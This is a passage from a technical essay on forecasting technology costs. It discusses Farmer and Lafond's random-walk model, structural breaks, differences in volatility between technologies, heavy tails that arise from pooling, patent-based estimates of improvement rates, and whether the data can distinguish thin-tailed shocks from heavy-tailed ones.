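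They then tried two exponential trends joined at a breakpoint, whose date they estimated from the data. This also fitted significantly better than a single exponential for all six measures. The broken trend had a better BIC than the smoothly accelerating curve for five of them, but the differences were too small to favour either model. Even with five records longer than a century, the team could show that the drift had changed but not whether it changed suddenly or gradually.

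Other researchers have been more confident about breaks. Nagy and colleagues cited William Nordhaus, who found a major break in computer speeds around the Second World War, and Amaya and Magee, who interpreted progress in wireless data transmission as a series of abrupt shifts. Nagy and colleagues did not regard their own breakpoints as technological revolutions. They repeated the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that someone who chooses the segments can tell almost any story. They also expected the broken trend to forecast poorly, because once a model allows one new trend, there is no reason to rule out another.

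Their case against a constant drift is good but not conclusive. The data are sparse and include only record-breaking performances. The statistical model allows successive deviations to be correlated but assumes that the correlation fades with time, so it leaves out random walks, which can produce a curve by chance. Unless the p-values for the broken trend are adjusted for the search over dates, they overstate the evidence for a break.

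If the drift did increase gradually, some apparent jumps are artefacts of measuring progress against the old rate. A technology that used to improve by 10% a year and now improves by 40% makes about four years of progress, at its old rate, in every ordinary year. Any one of those years looks like a jump, even though no shock has occurred.

### Whether breaks overwhelm forecasts

Farmer and Lafond reply that the breaks in their data are neither big nor frequent enough to make forecasting impossible. They did not remove the breaks before testing their model, so the forecast errors include the breaks' effect.

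Level shifts do limited damage to a random walk forecast. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue that structural breaks cause forecasts to fail, especially "location shifts", or changes in the average around which a series varies, but that a wrong model rarely does so by itself. A forecaster who uses a fixed trend line repeats the same error every year after a level shift, whereas a random walk forecast starts from the new cost. The shift still distorts the estimated drift, but less so as the estimation window grows.

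A change of drift harms forecasts more because its effect grows with the horizon. But forecast ranges can still be good after a moderate change, because the resulting error can fall within the usual uncertainty. For solar modules, a drift that is wrong by 0.05 puts a ten-year forecast off by 0.50, which is less than the forecast error's standard deviation of 0.54 with independent shocks and a 33-year window.

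Farmer and Lafond also varied the estimation window, using 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. If a technology's drift and volatility are constant, a longer window always reduces the expected forecast error. For ten-year forecasts with independent shocks, their formula gives average squared errors of 105, 32, 22 and 19 for the four windows, in units of the estimated yearly variance. If the drift often changes, old data become misleading, and errors should rise once the window passes some length. The actual errors kept falling up to 16 years, roughly as the constant model (with their preferred carry-over) predicted. Results were similar for windows of up to 35 years, though only five technologies had long enough records.

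This is evidence against frequent, large changes of drift, but the test would miss many moderate ones. Suppose the drift changed by Δμ five years ago. An estimate from those five years has a squared error of K²/5 on average. A 16-year window includes eleven years from before the break, so its squared error is

K²/16 + (11Δμ/16)².

With K at 0.15 and Δμ at 0.05, the short window gives 0.0045 and the long one 0.0026. The long window is better even though most of its data come from the old process. The short window is better only if the drift has changed by more than about 0.08, which for solar would mean progress had nearly stopped or nearly doubled in speed.

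The set of technologies also changes as the window grows, because each technology needs at least two more years of data than the number of changes in the window. The DNA sequencing series that Farmer and Lafond used has only 13 yearly values, so it drops out of the tests with windows of 12 and 16. Those tests, where old data should do the most harm, therefore exclude one of the clearest breaks in the data.

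## How far improvement rates and volatility differ between technologies

A fall of a third in one year is ordinary for DRAM, but for milk it would be about 19 standard deviations from the average change. Technologies differ so much in drift and volatility that pooling their records can produce a heavy tail even when no single technology has one. These differences also determine which technologies appear to make large jumps when jumps are measured in years of progress.

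The table gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates for six technologies, with the time each would take to halve its cost at its average rate. The last column gives the volatility expected from the drift alone, calculated with a formula explained below.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Years to halve cost | Expected volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
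| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 35 | 0.035 |
| US milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | 35 | 0.035 |

The technologies' volatilities differ by a factor of about 40. Short records can't explain a range that wide, because if shocks are normally distributed, a volatility estimated from 15 yearly changes has a standard error of only about 19% of its value.

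### Faster technologies vary more

Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies with the fastest progress also tend to have the largest yearly fluctuations. A straight line through their 53 technologies gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76|μ|,

with standard errors of 0.008 for the constant and 0.04 for the slope. The line accounts for 87% of the variance in volatility (R² = 0.87). They also fitted a line to the logarithms of both quantities, which gives

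K = e^(−0.68) × |μ|^0.72

with an R² of 0.73. On this version, a technology that improves twice as fast has a volatility about 65% higher.

The 87% depends heavily on five technologies: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Each has a drift of at least 0.36 in absolute value, while none of the other 48 exceeds 0.12. A few distant points can give a straight line a high R² even if the relation is loose among the rest. DNA sequencing is the most distant, and much of its volatility comes from the change of method in 2008. Before then, its volatility was about half of what the line predicts. The logarithmic fit depends less on these extremes and is probably the better guide.

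The relation would also be weaker if Farmer and Lafond had kept the technologies without significant improvement. US corn and onshore gas pipelines both have a drift of −0.02, for which the line gives a volatility of 0.035. Their actual volatilities are 0.17 and 0.14.

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the relation, but they offered two tentative explanations. Investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, so that the fields that improve fastest are also the least predictable. Or faster improvement may itself amplify fluctuations.

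The random-jump model from the discussion of irregular steps makes the idea of amplification more precise. If jumps arrive λ times a year and their sizes follow an exponential distribution, then

K = |μ|√(2/λ).

If fast technologies differ from slow ones only in having larger jumps, the jump frequency λ is the same for all and volatility is proportional to drift, which gives an exponent of 1 in the logarithmic fit. If they instead have more frequent jumps of the same size, volatility grows with the square root of drift, and the exponent is 0.5. The estimate is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.06, roughly four standard errors from either value, so fast technologies would have jumps that are both larger and more frequent. This is only a rough guide, since costs in the model never rise.

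### How pooling creates heavy tails

Suppose an analyst pools yearly surprises (log changes minus the technology's drift) from aluminium and DRAM. Both have normal shocks, with volatilities of 0.08 for aluminium and 0.38 for DRAM. If each supplies half the data, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances, 0.0754, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.27. The pooled histogram has a tall peak because aluminium's surprises cluster near zero, and long tails because DRAM's spread much more widely.

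For any pool of normal shocks, the excess kurtosis is

3 × Var(K²) / (E[K²])²,

where E and Var are the average and variance over all the pooled observations. It is zero only if every technology has the same volatility. Here it is 2.5. If DRAM supplies just a tenth of the data, the excess kurtosis rises to 12.6, because the large surprises are now rare compared with a much smaller pooled standard deviation.

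The next table shows the chance of an improvement at least this far above average, in pooled standard deviations.

| Size of surprise | One normal distribution | Half DRAM | One-tenth DRAM | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 76 | 1 in 144 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 325 | 1 in 617 |
| 10 | 1 in 130 billion trillion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 109,000 | 1 in 4,770 |

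When DRAM supplies a tenth of the pooled data, surprises of five standard deviations are more common than under the Student t distribution, even though every shock is normal. Further out in the tail, surprises become rarer than under the Student t, because no technology in the pool is more volatile than DRAM.

Normal shocks can have a heavy-tailed distribution when pooled across technologies with different volatilities. If 1/K² follows a gamma distribution across technologies, where K is a technology's volatility, the pooled shocks follow a Student t distribution exactly. An analyst who looked only at the pooled histogram could not distinguish this from heavy-tailed shocks within each technology, even with more data of the same kind.

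Pooling Farmer and Lafond's technologies would be very misleading. The five fast ones account for 12% of the 949 yearly changes but, given their published volatilities, about 79% of the pooled variance. If each technology's shocks were normal with its published volatility, the pool would contain about three improvements of five pooled standard deviations or more, nearly all of them in DRAM and DNA sequencing. A single normal distribution would produce almost none, and the Student t would produce one or two. If the analyst also forgot to subtract the drifts, the longer tail would be on the improvement side, because the most volatile technologies also have the fastest-falling costs.

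This is why Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by that technology's estimated volatility before pooling. This removes differences in volatility between technologies, but can't fully remove changes in volatility within one technology. Solar prices, for example, varied much less in the early 1980s than over the whole record. If a technology alternates between calm and turbulent periods, its yearly changes can have a heavy tail even though the shocks in each period are normally distributed. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of period is coming should allow for that tail, but a tail produced by pooling aluminium with DRAM is useless for forecasting either technology.

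### Why slow technologies have more ten-year jumps

Measuring jumps in years of progress adjusts for drift but not for volatility. A ten-year jump in aluminium requires a surprise of only 2.25 standard deviations, which normal noise produces in 1.2% of years. Over the 39 yearly changes on record, the chance of at least one such jump is 38%. A ten-year jump in DRAM requires a surprise of 10.7 standard deviations, with the price falling to a ninetieth of its former level in a year. The probability that normal noise produces such a fall is about 1 in 100 trillion trillion.

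Conversely, the following table shows what a surprise of 2.25 standard deviations would amount to for each technology. A year this good should come about once in 82 years.

| Technology | Fall in cost that year | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| US milk | 6% | 3.3 |
| Primary aluminium | 18% | 10 |
| Solar modules | 35% | 4.4 |
| Transistors | 65% | 2.1 |
| DRAM | 73% | 2.9 |
| DNA sequencing | 93% | 3.2 |

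A researcher who collected ten-year jumps would record the 18% fall in aluminium and ignore the 93% fall in DNA sequencing, although the two are equally unlikely.

How often such jumps occur depends on volatility relative to drift, so slow progress alone does not make them common. Milk improves as slowly as aluminium, but its price is far too steady for them. On Farmer and Lafond's straight line, a ten-year jump takes 5.1 standard deviations at a drift of −0.02, 9.4 at −0.10 and 11 at −0.50. A typical slow technology is therefore somewhat more prone to these jumps than a fast one, but normally distributed noise would still produce one only every few million years. Aluminium is prone to them because its volatility is more than twice the line's value for its drift.

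Slow drifts are also hard to measure. Aluminium's estimated drift of −0.02 has a standard error of about 0.013. Ordinary noise would produce a ten-year jump about once every eight years if the true drift were −0.01, but once every 2,700 years if it were −0.03. A count of ten-year jumps in slow technologies may therefore depend more on small errors in the estimated drift than on what happened in the year of the jump.

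### Predicting improvement rates from patents

A forecaster can estimate drift from past costs only if somebody recorded them. Researchers at MIT have tried to predict improvement rates from patents instead. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) used the 30 MIT domains, for which they had both patents and measured performance. The best predictor they found was the centrality of the earlier patents that a domain's patents cite. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents run through it.

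Patenting habits change over time, so the team compared each patent's centrality with its values in 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network and ranked the patent against others filed in the same year. To choose a predictor, they repeatedly picked half the domains at random, fitted a regression to them and used it to predict the other half's improvement rates. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

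Triulzi and Magee published the observed and predicted rates for all 30 domains. The rates are yearly log changes in performance, so they are positive when a technology improves.

| Domain | Observed rate | Predicted from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Milling machines | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Solar power | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
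| Integrated circuits | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 |

The prediction is within a factor of two of the observed rate for 21 of the 30 domains. That is good for a method that uses no performance data from the domain it predicts. However, these predictions appear to come from a regression fitted to all 30 domains, so errors for a new domain would probably be larger. The observed rates also depend on the period covered. The genome data, for example, end in 2004, before sequencing costs fell rapidly.

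Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee then extended the method to nearly every technology with US patents in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They sorted the patents into 1,757 domains, using overlaps between the American and international classification systems to find the patents that best represent each technology. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the domains cover 97% of the US patent system, whereas the original 30 covered less than 15%.

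The predicted rates are heavily skewed. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, and a small number improve far faster. The slowest, at 2% a year, is mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles. The fastest, at 216%, covers systems for exchanging information over multiple channels. Most of the domains predicted to outpace integrated circuits depend on software and algorithms. Having many patents was not a strong sign of fast improvement.

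The fastest predicted rates are the least reliable. In the published figures for the 30 domains, an increase of 0.1 in average centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the predicted rate by nearly 1.9, so small differences in centrality change the prediction a great deal at the top of the scale. Electronic computation has the highest centrality of the 30, and its predicted rate is three times too high. No measured domain improved faster than 0.65 a year, so a predicted rate of 216% is an extrapolation well beyond the data. The low and middle predictions are more credible, and they suggest that the slowly improving chemicals in the databases are closer to the typical technology than the computer hardware is.

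Even a predicted rate within a factor of two of the observed rate is too imprecise for judging jumps. With solar's volatility of 0.15, a ten-year jump would take 5.7 standard deviations at the observed rate and 9.7 at the predicted rate. The patent method also estimates only average rates, so it can't show whether a domain's progress is smooth.

### Connected components and slow progress

McNerney and colleagues' component model helps explain why some designs improve in leaps, and it may also explain why some technologies improve faster than others. In the simplest case, each attempt to redesign a component changes the costs of d components, including that one, and succeeds if their combined cost falls.

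More connections make success less likely because several things have to go right at once. Suppose new costs are random draws between 0 and 1 and every component has already reached 0.1. An attempt then succeeds with probability

(0.1d)^d / d!,

which is 1 in 10 if the component affects only itself, 1 in 50 if it affects two and 1 in 222 if it affects three.

After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to

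(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The number of components has no effect on this long-run exponent. With γ at 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if d is 1 but lowers it by only 21% if d is 3. McNerney and colleagues point out that real technologies commonly show reductions of about 20% per doubling of production, which is a rough stand-in for attempts.

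If the total number of attempts grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls by g/(γd) a year, where d is the number of connections per component. Transistors improve 25 times as fast as aluminium. If γ and g were the same for both, aluminium would need 25 times as many connections per component for connections alone to explain the gap. That seems implausible, so other differences must matter too.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, add one such difference. In their model, inventors in all fields draw on a common stock of ideas that grows exponentially at rate r, and a technology improves at a rate of A·r/d. The factor A reflects how strongly performance responds to a design change, such as making a part larger or smaller. Basnet and Magee also use the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation of why the number of connections differs.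 Chip designers can keep components largely independent because chips process information at very low power. Machines that carry a lot of power need closely matched parts, and they produce side effects, such as heat, that designers must control.

Counting such connections directly would require interviewing engineers about every product. Basnet and Magee instead counted keywords in the 100 most-cited patents of each of 27 domains (*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, 2017). They read 60 patents to find words that usually signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect, and chose "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "problem" because inventors often use it to mean an opportunity.

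Aircraft patents used these words most and CT scanner patents least. The correlation between a domain's improvement rate and the inverse of its word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random groups of 14 domains. This supports the prediction, but word counts account for only about 31% of the variance in improvement rates. Mechanical patents may also use words like "prevent" and "failure" more often than electronic ones as a matter of style, in which case the correlation would partly reflect differences in writing style.

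The design model may also help explain why volatility rises with drift. Consider a product so tightly connected that every attempt redraws the whole design. After t attempts, the next one has a chance of about 1/t of being the best so far. If attempts grow at rate g, there are about g·t new ones in a year, so improvements arrive about g times a year regardless of the product's complexity. Complexity affects only their size, which averages 1/(γd) in logarithms and follows an exponential distribution. The random-jump formula then gives

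K = |μ|√(2/g),

so volatility is proportional to drift among technologies with the same g. The predicted ratio is too high, however. With g at 0.25, about the growth rate of solar capacity, volatility would be 2.8 times drift, compared with 1.5 for solar modules and a slope of 0.76 on Farmer and Lafond's line. A product with many separate components would have a lower ratio, because their improvements partly average out.

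How much they average out depends on the bottlenecks. A component with many connections may not be a bottleneck, because its cost can also fall when an inventor redesigns a different component that affects it. If a motor affects six parts but a bracket affects only itself and the motor, redesigning the bracket is an easier way to lower the motor's cost. For each component, McNerney and colleagues therefore take the smallest d among the components that affect it, including the component itself. The highest of these values determines the product's long-run rate of improvement, and the number of components that share it determines how steady progress is.

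A product with a single bottleneck improves in the random staircase described earlier. After a large improvement in the bottleneck, the product's cost falls faster for a while, because much of the remaining cost comes from the next-slowest component, which inventors can improve more easily. Progress slows again once the original bottleneck dominates the cost. An analyst could mistake the leap and the faster progress after it for a structural break, even though the underlying process had not changed.

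## Whether the data can tell thin tails from heavy ones

Farmer and Lafond removed the differences in volatility between technologies before pooling the forecast errors, and they reported "little evidence for heavy tails". They had looked at heavy tails mainly to explain why the real errors were so much larger than a simple random walk implies.

### The simulation behind the finding

Farmer and Lafond tested whether heavy tails could explain why real forecast errors were larger than the model predicted. They simulated random walks whose shocks followed a Student t distribution with 3 or 7 degrees of freedom, and measured how the forecast errors grew with the horizon. The heavy-tailed shocks raised the errors mostly at short horizons, but the real errors were too large at long horizons as well. Carry-over from one shock to the next could explain this pattern. Farmer and Lafond concluded that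 heavy tails were "not the most important source of discrepancy".

The pattern arises because a forecast error has two parts, new shocks and error in the estimated drift, and both are divided by the estimated volatility. If shocks are heavy-tailed, most five-year windows contain no extreme shock, so the volatility estimate is usually too low and later shocks look large relative to it. An extreme shock inside the window distorts the estimated drift but also raises the estimated volatility, so the drift error does not grow relative to the volatility. With a five-year window, new shocks account for 83% of the expected squared error at one year and only 20% at twenty, so errors at long horizons contain very little information about tails.

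Farmer and Lafond added heavy tails only to a random walk without carry-over. Their simulation shows that heavy tails cannot replace carry-over as an explanation, but it does not test whether shocks both have heavy tails and carry over.

Moderate carry-over, heavy-tailed shocks and occasional changes of drift could together produce much the same errors as strong carry-over and normal shocks, and some of Farmer and Lafond's other results fit that combination. Even with θ at 0.63, the model slightly underestimated the errors at the shortest horizons. With θ at 0.25, close to the average of the individual series, the model was weakly rejected at horizons of one to six years and acceptable at longer ones. In both cases the model fell short at the horizons where heavy tails would add most to the errors. Farmer and Lafond also made forecasts with the carry-over model. The best value of θ was 0.26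 for one-year forecasts, 0.40 for two-year forecasts and 0.66 for ten-year forecasts, whereas a process with a single θ would have the same best value at every horizon. These estimates are imprecise, since even the best value improved the forecasts by only a few per cent.

Their comparison of the whole error distribution with a Student t cannot distinguish thin tails from heavy ones either, because cumulative curves differ very little in the tails. If errors of more than five units were twice as common as the benchmark implies, the curves would be less than 0.004 apart at that point. Even with 6,391 independent errors, chance alone would produce a largest difference of 0.017 or more one time in twenty, and the real errors are not independent because they overlap heavily.

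### Too few years to count rare jumps

The 53 series contain 1,002 yearly costs and therefore 949 yearly changes. If a jump of a given size has probability p each year, the chance of seeing none in 949 independent changes is (1−p)^949, which equals 5% when p is 0.32%. An analyst who found no such jump in the data could conclude only that its frequency was probably below about 0.3% a year. A rate of 0.3% would mean about one jump every three centuries in a single technology, or one every six years across fifty technologies.

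The next table gives the number of unexpectedly large improvements that 949 changes should contain, assuming that each technology's true volatility is known.

| Size of surprise | Expected number, normal | Expected number, Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Chance of none under the Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.3 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.0003 | 1.5 | 21% |
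| 10 standard deviations | practically 0 | 0.2 | 82% |

One confirmed surprise of five standard deviations would be strong evidence against normal shocks, but finding none would be weak evidence that shocks are normal, because such surprises are rare even under the Student t. Researchers would need about 1,850 changes, or 35 years of data for each of the 53 technologies, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one under that distribution. For a surprise of ten standard deviations, they would need about 14,300 changes, or 270 years of data for each technology.

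Surprises of three standard deviations are more useful for telling thin tails from heavy ones. If shocks were normal, five or more such surprises would occur only about 1% of the time.

All these figures are calculated as if the changes were independent. They are not, because many of the chemical records cover the same years and depend on the same raw materials. If the data are equivalent to only half as many independent changes, the limit on the frequency of an unseen jump doubles to about 0.6% a year.

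### The ceiling on a standardised change

As the DNA sequencing record showed, a jump raises the volatility used to judge it, and this limits how extreme any change can look. The extreme case is a record of n changes in which one differs from the others by J and the others are identical. The average then lies J/n away from the identical values, so the unusual change is J(n−1)/n from the average. The standard deviation is J/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

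(n−1)/√n,

and no change in any record of that length can be further from the average in standard deviations, however large J is.

| Technology | Yearly changes | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Sorbitol | 7 | 2.3 |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 3.2 |
| Solar modules | 33 | 5.6 |
| US milk | 78 | 8.7 |

A change of five standard deviations is possible only in a series of at least 27 changes. Only six of the 53 technologies have a series that long: milk, transistors, DRAM, solar modules, primary aluminium and primary magnesium. Together they supply 262 of the 949 changes. A change of ten standard deviations would need at least 102 changes, more than any of the series has. An analyst who standardised every series in this way would therefore find no ten-standard-deviation jumps, whatever the true distribution of jump sizes.

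Leaving out the year being tested removes the ceiling. The 2008 fall in the cost of DNA sequencing then comes to about 4.9 units instead of 2.7, measured against the average and volatility of the other eleven changes, with an allowance for the uncertainty in that average. If shocks were normal, this figure would follow a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, and a fall that large would have a probability of about 1 in 3,400. Because the fall was the most extreme of twelve changes, the fair figure is closer to 1 in 280. That is still surprising, but much less so than a fall of five standard deviations would be if the volatility were known.

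### A benchmark that already has heavy tails

Farmer and Lafond's method leaves out the year being forecast and estimates volatility only from earlier changes. But because it uses a five-year window, even normal shocks would produce scaled forecast errors that follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. That distribution is itself heavy-tailed, which makes it harder to distinguish heavy-tailed shocks from normal ones.

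The large values come mostly from windows that happened to be calm. If shocks are normal, about one window in 47 gives a volatility estimate less than a third of the true value. In such a window, an ordinary shock of 1.7 true standard deviations measures more than five estimated standard deviations, so an analyst has to separate real jumps from these false ones.

For normal shocks, the chance of an error larger than x units eventually falls as x⁻⁴, so doubling x makes it 16 times smaller. For shocks from a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, it falls as x⁻³, so doubling x makes it eight times smaller. For a Student t with 7 degrees of freedom, it falls as x⁻⁴, just as it does for normal shocks, because errors in the estimated volatility dominate the tail. When the window is this short, we therefore cannot use the rate at which the tail thins out to detect moderately heavy-tailed shocks.

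The Student t benchmark is also approximate. Lafond and colleagues checked it by simulating 200 technologies over 50 years, with normal shocks that carried over from one year to the next. With five-year windows and estimated volatilities, the errors departed slightly from the Student t even though no shock was heavy-tailed. The departure was smaller with forty-year windows or with the true volatility. A small mismatch in the real data could therefore come from the approximation.

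Longer windows would bring the benchmark closer to a normal distribution, but few technologies have enough data for them. With a window of twenty changes, the number of one-year forecasts drops from 684 to 161. These cover only twelve technologies, and 58 of the 161 are for milk.

### Kurtosis and tail-index tests

A more direct approach is to study the yearly changes themselves. *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (2026) illustrates the usual tools on financial returns linked to the energy transition. One is the QQ-plot, which sets the sorted data against the values a normal distribution would give, so that heavy tails bend away from a straight line at both ends. Another is the Jarque–Bera test, which combines skewness S (a measure of asymmetry) and excess kurtosis κ:

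JB = (n/6) × (S² + κ²/4).

In a large normal sample, the Jarque-Bera (JB) statistic exceeds 6 about 5% of the time. The returns had excess kurtosis and clearly departed from normality, so the paper uses a Student t model as a practical compromise, without assuming that the returns follow it exactly.

With 949 symmetric changes, an excess kurtosis of about 0.39 would be enough to reject normality. This threshold does not apply directly to technology costs, because estimating each record's average and volatility from the same changes biases the kurtosis downward when records are short. For n changes from a normal distribution, the expected excess kurtosis is 3(n−1)/(n+1) − 3, or −0.46 for twelve changes. A pool of short, moderately heavy-tailed records could therefore have an excess kurtosis near zero and appear normal.

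Carry-over hides part of the tail too. If each change combines two shocks, its excess kurtosis equals that of the shocks multiplied by

(1+θ⁴)/(1+θ²)².

This factor is 0.87 when θ is 0.27 and 0.59 when θ is 0.63. To correct both problems, one can compare the pooled kurtosis of the real data with that of simulated data sets, as Farmer and Lafond did for their forecast errors.

A tail-index test looks only at the largest surprises. If the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), the Hill estimator recovers α from the k largest values:

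α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀),

where x₀ is the next largest value after those k. A lower α means a heavier tail, and the standard error is roughly α̂/√k. Taking the top 5% of 949 surprises on the improvement side gives k = 47. With known volatilities, shocks from a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom would give an estimate of about 2.5, plus or minus 0.4. Normal shocks would give about 4.7, plus or minus 0.7, although a normal distribution has no finite tail index. An estimate of 4 or 5 would therefore not show that costs follow a power law, and this test needs simulated benchmarks as well. The ceiling on standardised changes also trims the very values the estimator uses, which makes the tail look thinner.

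### Comparing whole distributions

A likelihood comparison makes better use of the data because every change counts, including the small ones. The analyst fits several distributions and asks under which one the observed changes were most probable. Besides the normal and the Student t, a natural candidate is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that decline exponentially:

f(x) = exp(−√2|x−μ|/K) / (√2K).

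The table shows how well such a comparison should work on average if each technology's drift and volatility were known and each rival distribution had its best-fitting width. A log-likelihood difference of 3 means the data are about 20 times as probable under one distribution as under the other.

| True shocks | Rival distribution | Typical odds after 15 changes | Log-likelihood difference after 949 changes |
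|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.8 to 1 | 39 |
| Normal | Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | 1.2 to 1 | 10 |
| Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.2 to 1 | 9 |

Fifteen changes from a single technology are hardly enough to distinguish any of these pairs. With the pooled data, it should be easy to distinguish normal shocks from a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, even if estimating the volatilities and the links between chemicals used up half the information. With that loss, the other two comparisons would be much less certain. So the existing data could probably be used to answer a simple version of the question, if somebody ran the test.

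The answer would come mainly from the middle of the distribution, though, and would not determine the chance of an extreme jump. The Laplace and the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom give almost the same chance of an improvement at least three standard deviations above average, 1 in 139 and 1 in 144. At ten standard deviations, the chance is 1 in 2.8 million under the Laplace and 1 in 4,770 under the Student t. So two distributions that the data can barely separate may differ almost 600-fold in the chance of an extreme jump, the event that matters most.

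The remaining obstacle is that the volatilities are unknown. Partial pooling deals with this by estimating all technologies together, on the assumption that their volatilities come from a common distribution. A simple version is

Δyⱼₜ = μⱼ + Kⱼεⱼₜ

log Kⱼ ~ Normal(a + b·log|μⱼ|, s²),

where Δyⱼₜ is the log change of technology j in year t, and the shocks εⱼₜ have a variance of 1 and follow whichever distribution the analyst is testing. The constants a and b express the tendency of faster technologies to be more volatile, and s measures how far individual technologies depart from it. Sorbitol, with seven changes, would get a volatility close to what is typical for its drift, while milk's 78 changes would largely determine its own. One jump could no longer raise a short record's volatility without limit, which removes the hard ceiling.

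The model would also need to allow for carry-over and possible breaks. Otherwise it would treat the four years of rapid progress in DNA sequencing as several independent extreme shocks. Volatility that changes over time within a technology is harder to separate from heavy tails, and most of the series are probably too short to tell the two apart.

### What researchers have tried so far

There seems to be no published test of this kind on yearly technology costs. No title in the bibliography of Lafond's review chapter suggests one, which is weak evidence that none exists.

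Zadourian (2024), in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, considers heavy-tailed noise, but in production. The thesis derives an equation for how the distribution of cumulative production changes from year to year, for any distribution of production shocks. Zadourian applies it to normal shocks and to Lorentzian shocks, which follow a Student t with 1 degree of freedom and have no finite variance. With normal shocks, the logarithm of cumulative production eventually grows steadily. With Lorentzian shocks, one enormous negative shock can almost stop production, so there is a sizeable chance that production stays very low for a long time. Zadourian chose both distributions to illustrate the theory, so the examples are not evidence of which one real industries follow.

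In the model, a heavy tail in production could carry over to costs through Wright's law. Suppose an industry has made 100 units so far and would normally make 25 this year, a log change in cumulative production of 0.22. If it makes twice as many this year, the log change is 0.41, so a log production shock of 0.69 adds only 0.18. If it makes twenty times as many, the log change is 1.79, so a shock of 3.0 adds 1.57. Accumulation therefore removes most of an ordinary fluctuation but only about half of an enormous one. With solar's w of 0.35, the twentyfold increase would make the cost 42% lower than it would be with normal production.

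The closest example of pooling across technologies is Wagenvoort's thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). It uses regularities shared by 120 adoption histories to make Bayesian forecasts, which start from what is typical of other technologies and adjust to each technology's own data. Wagenvoort reports that the forecast ranges are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside them about as often as they should. The 90% range for solar generation in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. A similar method could work for costs, but good calibration at the 90% level would not show how heavy the tails are, because normal and heavy-tailed models can have similar 90% ranges and still imply very different sizes for a 1-in-1,000 event.

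### Firms and countries

Growth rates of firms are a useful comparison because the samples are far larger. Since the 1990s, researchers studying thousands of firms have found that yearly growth rates have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, often close to the Laplace. Heavy tails are easy to detect in samples this large. For example, following five thousand firms for ten years gives 50,000 growth rates. A Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom would put about 80 of them at least five standard deviations above the mean, while a normal distribution would almost certainly put none there.

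Firm data also suggest a test that researchers could apply to technology costs. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) studies forecasts of firms' sales using a model that combines normal shocks with temporary shocks that follow a Student t distribution. In this model, an unusually large rise in revenue probably came from a temporary shock, so it is likely to fade. A forecaster who treats large and small changes alike will make predictable errors after the large ones. In the simulations, these errors almost disappeared when the temporary shocks were normal.

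A random walk forecast of costs assumes that every shock lasts, whatever its size. If unusually large cost changes tend to reverse the following year while smaller ones persist, the heavy tail probably comes from data errors and brief shortages. If large changes persist too, they are more likely to be real jumps in technology. Checking this requires only the direction and size of the following year's change, so it could be informative even though nobody can measure the far tail.

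Heavy tails in firm growth are not direct evidence of heavy tails in technology data, because a firm can double its sales overnight by buying a competitor, and an industry's average cost has no equivalent. National output is a closer parallel because it adds up the activity of many firms, and researchers have found that its growth also has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If shocks to firms were independent and no firm were very large, the shocks would mostly cancel out and national growth would be close to normal. One likely reason for the heavy tails is that recessions and financial crises hit many firms at once. Average technology costs are also exposed to shared shocks, such as a rise in the price of oil that affects every maker of a petrochemical in the same year.

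## Whether heavy-tailed inventions make performance jump

The value of inventions is even more unequal than the growth of firms, and a few patents and products earn most of the money. This inequality would imply jumps in technology performance only if the most valuable inventions were also the largest technical improvements and stood out from all the smaller improvements made in the same year.

### A few inventions hold most of the value

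*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) brought together eight data sets on what innovations earned. Two came from a survey of inventions whose owners applied for German patents in 1977 and paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep them in force for the full term. The others covered university royalties, startup investments and profits from new drugs.

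| Sample | Cases | Share of value in top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions from Germany | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Inventions from the US | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' patent licences | 350–466 | about 92% | 0.61–0.65 |
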